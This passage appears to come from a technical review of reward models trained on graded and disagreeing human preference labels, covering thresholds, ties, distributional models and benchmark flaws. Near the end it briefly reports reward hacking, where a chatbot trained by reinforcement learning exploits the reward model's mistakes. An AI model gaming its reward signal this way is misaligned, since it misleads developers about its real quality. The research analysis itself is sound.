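The ordered-logit model can also predict how strongly a rater will prefer an answer. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact level 29.7 percent of the time and came within one level 72.5 percent of the time. For HelpSteer3, the paper reports about 55 and 85 percent. The model predicted the exact level for 60.2 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs it had trained on, so it had partly memorised them.

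The team also trained models with the older losses first and then fitted thresholds to the finished scores. The best of these models predicted 16.1 percent of levels exactly and came within one level 48.7 percent of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues infer that the model has to learn thresholds and scores together. However, they fitted the later thresholds to the training pairs, where the model's score gaps were probably larger than on new pairs. The margin model came within one level on 77.8 percent of training pairs and 48.7 percent of test pairs. Fitting the six thresholds to a few hundred pairs held out from training would take little work and make the comparison fairer.

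### Can shared thresholds absorb raters' habits?

If thresholds learned from the data could correct for raters with different cut-points, projects would have less need to estimate each rater's severity. An experiment in the paper seems to support this. The team added "systematic shift noise" to the HelpSteer2 labels. The paper describes this noise as a model of annotators who consistently overestimate or underestimate the strength of their preferences. With every label shifted, the RewardBench average was 84.6 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the original labels.

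The experiment adds noise by moving each label up or down one level with equal probability, regardless of who gave it. A rater with unusual cut-points would instead move labels mostly in one direction. The experiment therefore tests small random errors, which largely cancel out over thousands of pairs, rather than consistent differences between raters.

The shifts also never reverse a preference. "Slightly better" becomes "better" or a tie, and "much better" becomes "better" or stays the same. RewardBench scores depend only on which answer the model rates higher, so the small change in the result is not surprising. When the team replaced labels with random ones, which can reverse a preference, the average fell to 80.4 percent with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7 percent with half and 53.2 percent with all.

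A simple calculation shows what one shared set of thresholds can do. Suppose one rater's threshold for "much better" is 1 and another's is 3, and the model learns a single threshold of 2:

| True gap | First rater says "much better" | Second rater says it | Average | Model with threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 5% | 16% | 12% |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 95% | 73% | 84% | 88% |

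If the project assigns answers to the two raters at random, the shared threshold describes their average behaviour quite well. But suppose the second rater grades all the programming questions. Because this rater is cautious, they say "much better" 27 percent of the time when the true gap between answers is 2, and the model can match that rate only by learning a gap of 1.

Shared thresholds can account for habits common to all raters, but not for differences between raters who see different material. Modeling those differences requires separate thresholds for each rater, or at least a separate severity parameter, and these can be learned only from individual ratings that identify the rater. Afsharrad and colleagues trained on one combined label per pair, so their model could not learn them.

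### Ratings as shares of a crowd

A different justification for graded labels treats them as estimates of public opinion. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn each label into a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, such as 0 for "second better", 0.5 for "same" and 1 for "first better". They then train with the soft-label loss. Their one assumption is that the labels are right on average:

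$$E[Z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

The right side is the share of the whole population that would prefer the first answer. If that share is 80 percent, raters limited to two options satisfy the condition when 80 percent choose the first answer. With a "same" option, they satisfy it if 60 percent choose the first answer and 40 percent choose "same", because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

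Both scales give the same average label, but the labels on the three-level scale have a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.16 on the other. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their condition, adding levels to a two-option scale never makes a reward model more likely to fit random noise, and usually makes it less likely.

The experiments used two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, each trained five times on every kind of label. On RewardBench, Llama scored 76.7 percent with two-level labels, 80.2 percent with three levels and 81.0 percent with five. Gemma scored 82.4 percent with two levels and 85.8 percent with either three or five. Most of the improvement came from adding a middle option to the two-level labels.

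However, the team simulated these labels instead of collecting them from people. It used a larger reward model to supply the "true" shares, then drew labels at random in a way that satisfied its assumption. The experiment shows that finer scales help if the assumption holds, but it doesn't test whether human ratings satisfy it.

Averaging preference labels can confuse how strongly people prefer an answer with how many people prefer it. Suppose everyone finds the first of two answers slightly better. If "slightly better" is labeled 0.75, the average label is 0.75, even though everyone prefers that answer. Now suppose three-quarters of people strongly prefer the first answer and a quarter strongly prefer the second. With labels of 1 and 0, the average is again 0.75, so a reward model trained on the average learns the same target in both cases.

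Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75 percent of the population would prefer the answer. This would give the label a definite meaning, but raters would have to predict other people's opinions instead of reporting their own.

The "wisdom of the crowd" condition takes its name from a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The average of 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Averaging works that well only when individual errors cancel out. The British, Australian and New Zealand eye doctors who graded the same infants' eyes formed two groups with different averages, and adding more doctors to either group would not have closed the gap.

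### Should a project keep ties?

Developers often discard ties because the basic Bradley-Terry loss has no place for them. Liu and colleagues note that Meta's team collected four levels of preference for Llama 3, but merged the top two levels for training and discarded the rest. To see what ties are worth, they trained models on 32,768 pairs while varying the share of ties:

| Share of ties | Llama, data like the training data | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, data like the training data | Gemma, RewardBench |
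|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Including some ties in training raised accuracy by about half a point to two points on data like the training data, but results on RewardBench were mixed. Training only on ties failed because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

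Ties had a larger effect on the models' confidence. The team measured the gap between predictions and the simulated shares with a penalty that grows quickly when a model is confidently wrong. When a quarter of the pairs were tied, the penalty fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma.

Every row uses the same number of pairs, so each tie replaced a pair with a clear winner. A project that keeps the ties it has already collected would also gain extra data. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, got better results after removing probable ties, but they trained language models directly and judged them by their answers. The simulated ties in these rows were usually pairs with close scores, while real ties can also come from raters who didn't look carefully or from a vote that split evenly.

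### Reward models that predict disagreement

All the losses so far train a model to produce one score per answer, so at best it can signal disagreement with a small gap between two answers' scores. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models often fail to predict a small gap when raters disagree. On HelpSteer2, a model trained by regression on combined ratings predicted an average gap of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When each answer had at least one rater who strongly preferred it, the predicted gap was 1.34, much closer to the figure for an agreed winner.

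To represent disagreement, the team trained a model that outputs a mean and a variance for each answer's score. The difference between two answers' scores follows a bell curve, which fixed cut-points divide into ratings. A difference below 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training compares the predicted share of each rating with its share among the actual raters.

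Suppose two answers have means of 3 and 2. The predicted ratings depend on the standard deviation of each answer's score:

| Standard deviation of each score | Second significantly better | Second slightly better | Tie | First slightly better | First significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 92% | 4% |
| 1 | 4% | 11% | 22% | 28% | 36% |

The gap between the means is the same in both rows, but the model predicts near agreement in the first and a wide range of opinions in the second. This calculation treats the two scores as independent. In training, the team lets the scores rise and fall together when many raters call the pair a tie, since a person who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other.

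A second model uses HelpSteer2's individual ratings. It outputs a probability for each of the five grades, and training brings those probabilities closer to the grades the raters gave. It can therefore represent an even split between raters who give an answer a 1 and raters who give it a 5, which a single bell curve cannot.

### Testing against several raters

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on pairs that several people had rated. One measure was how often the model's favourite matched an individual rater's choice. The other was how well the model could tell strongly divisive pairs from pairs on which raters agreed. On this second measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

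| Reward model | MultiPref, choice | MultiPref, divisive pairs | HelpSteer2, choice | HelpSteer2, divisive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority vote | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-grade probabilities | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

For the Bradley-Terry models, a small gap between scores was treated as a sign of disagreement. It detected disagreement slightly worse than chance, and keeping every vote in the training data didn't help. Models that predict a distribution detected disagreement better without losing much accuracy, so a model can learn something about which answers people disagree about.

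They didn't learn much, though. A score of 0.648 means that, given one divisive pair and one agreed pair, the model identifies the divisive pair about 65 percent of the time. Each test set contained fewer than 80 strongly divisive pairs, which makes each figure uncertain by roughly 0.04. The difference between the two new models on HelpSteer2 could therefore be due to chance.

Because no one rated the same answer twice, the predicted spread also can't distinguish firm, opposing tastes from random error.

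### A probability for each score from 1 to 9

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that outputs a probability for each score from 1 to 9, taken from the probabilities that a language model gives to the digits "1" to "9" as its next word. The chance that one answer beats another is the chance that a score drawn from the first answer's distribution is higher than a score drawn from the second's. Training raises this chance for the preferred answer.

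The paper argues that such a distribution can have two peaks and so capture disagreement among annotators. But the 130,000 training examples come mostly from two public datasets with one preferred answer per pair, so they rarely give direct evidence of a split. Training shifts probability towards a rating of 9 for winning answers and towards 1 for losing answers. The main experiments test whether the model picks the right answer and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. None compares a predicted distribution with the ratings several people gave the same answer.

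An extended version of the method does more to give scores a fixed meaning. People and AI judges label some answers "good", "normal" or "bad", and training moves those answers' scores towards 7 to 9, 4 to 6 or 1 to 3, respectively. In a test on 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad answers chosen by experts, the extended model mostly scored the good ones 7 to 9 and the bad ones 1 to 3. A developer could use such scores to reject every answer to a prompt when all of them score low, which ordinary Bradley-Terry scores don't allow.

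The method ranks answers by the mean of each answer's score distribution. Using the most likely score instead lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points because it produced so many ties. But using the mean again assumes that the scores are evenly spaced, even though the paper describes them as ordinal. It also hides two peaks in a distribution. If one answer is equally likely to get a 3 or a 9 and another always gets a 5, each would win half the time, but the first would rank higher because its mean is 6.

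### Giving the spread a scale

When raters only say which answer they prefer, their choices don't determine the scale of a model that outputs a mean and a spread for each answer. Suppose two answers have means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1. The model predicts that 76 percent of raters will prefer the first. Doubling all four numbers leaves that prediction unchanged, so a spread of 2 doesn't indicate more disagreement than a spread of 1 unless something fixes the scale. The model of Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem by using graded preferences with fixed cut-points.

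Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, fix the scale with two reference levels, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. For each answer, the model also learns the probability that its quality exceeds each level. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points on the standard bell curve that match those probabilities, the standard deviation $s$ and the mean $r$ are

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1$$

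Suppose the levels are −1 and 1, and an answer has an 84 percent chance of exceeding the lower level and a 50 percent chance of exceeding the upper one. Then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 2. If the chance of exceeding the lower level were 98 percent instead, $z_1$ would be about 2, so the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be about 1.

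These extra labels come from an existing reward model or an AI judge, not from human raters. The model or judge scores each answer, and two cut-offs divide the scores into three classes. The labels can fix the scale mathematically, but part of the learned spread then reflects how predictable the AI judge is rather than how much people disagree. The main experiments don't check the spread against repeated human ratings.

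The extra labels did raise accuracy on RewardBench. The table shows two of the four datasets, with Llama 3.2 3B as the starting model and DeepSeek V4 Flash as the AI judge. PPE-Preference is a benchmark built from people's choices between chatbot answers:

| Training data | Reward model | RewardBench | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry with vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% |
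| MultiPref | Mean and spread | 73.2% | 57.7% |
| MultiPref | Mean and spread, with AI labels | 80.4% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley-Terry with vote shares | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean and spread | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean and spread, with AI labels | 83.8% | 61.4% |

The labels made little difference on PPE-Preference. They also gave the new model information that the others lacked, since the AI judge had already assessed the quality of every answer. Training a Bradley-Terry model with the same labels would show how much of the gain comes from fixing the scale and how much from copying a capable judge. Fang and colleagues found that half of the AI labels preserved most of the benefit, which lowers the cost of labeling but doesn't separate these two effects.

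### Benchmarks with one right answer

Most of these experiments measure success by whether the reward model gives a designated correct answer the higher score. That measure suits a wrong calculation or a dangerous instruction, but it gives no credit for representing disagreement accurately. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer the first of two answers and a benchmark counts that answer as correct. Three reward models predict different shares:

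| Predicted share preferring the first answer | Benchmark result | Average penalty against individual raters |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Correct | 0.67 |
| 99% | Correct | 1.85 |
| 45% | Wrong | 0.72 |

The penalty is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each person's choice. By that measure, the model that predicts 45 percent is almost as good as the perfect one, and the model that predicts 99 percent is far worse. The benchmark ranks the 99 percent model above the 45 percent model.

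A fair test of a reward model's predicted spread of ratings needs several people's ratings for each pair, as in the test sets Zhang and colleagues used. Reporting confidence scores isn't enough if the test still has one correct answer per pair. Fang and colleagues report such scores on RewardBench, where a model does best by being certain of the designated winner.

Benchmarks that use an AI judge have a similar weakness. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge named a winner in 73.8 percent of pairs that divided people and 73.1 percent of pairs with an agreed winner. They then used their five-grade model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores answers to real users' requests. They judged that 21 of the 50 prompts the model rated most divisive involved a dispute over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge favoured complying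 in all 21. In six other cases, one chatbot had asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and that chatbot lost in five of them.

A chatbot trained to refuse doubtful requests or ask for clarification would therefore lose points on this benchmark for following a defensible policy. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general tests of ability. A model that predicts disagreement is useful for this even if no one trains a chatbot with it.

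### When one answer has to win

Fang and colleagues are the only group that predicts a spread and also reports training a chatbot. They used their reward models to train Llama 3.2 1B by reinforcement learning on 20,000 examples, then used a separate reward model, UltraRM-13b, to score its answers to 500 new prompts. The scores stayed high throughout training with the AI-labelled reward models, but soon fell with a reward model trained on majority votes or one with an unanchored spread. Fang and colleagues attribute the fall to reward hacking, in which the chatbot learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

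The team also used the spread to choose among several answers to the same prompt. Instead of the mean, it ranked answers by a low point on each answer's bell curve:

$$r_q = r + \Phi^{-1}(q)\,s$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the value below which a share $q$ of the standard normal distribution lies. Suppose answer A has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and answer B has a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A has the higher mean, but B has the higher 10th percentile, at 4.9 compared with 3.4 for A. In the experiment, using low percentiles led to choices that UltraRM-13b scored higher.

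Why this helped depends on what the spread represents. If a wide spread means the reward model's estimate of an answer's quality is uncertain, avoiding such answers protects against its mistakes. If it means people disagree, the same rule favours answers that few people dislike over answers that many people love and some hate. A company might reasonably want that for a general-purpose chatbot, but users with unusual tastes would get fewer of the answers they prefer. UltraRM-13b gives each answer a single score, so this experiment can't show which users gained or lost.
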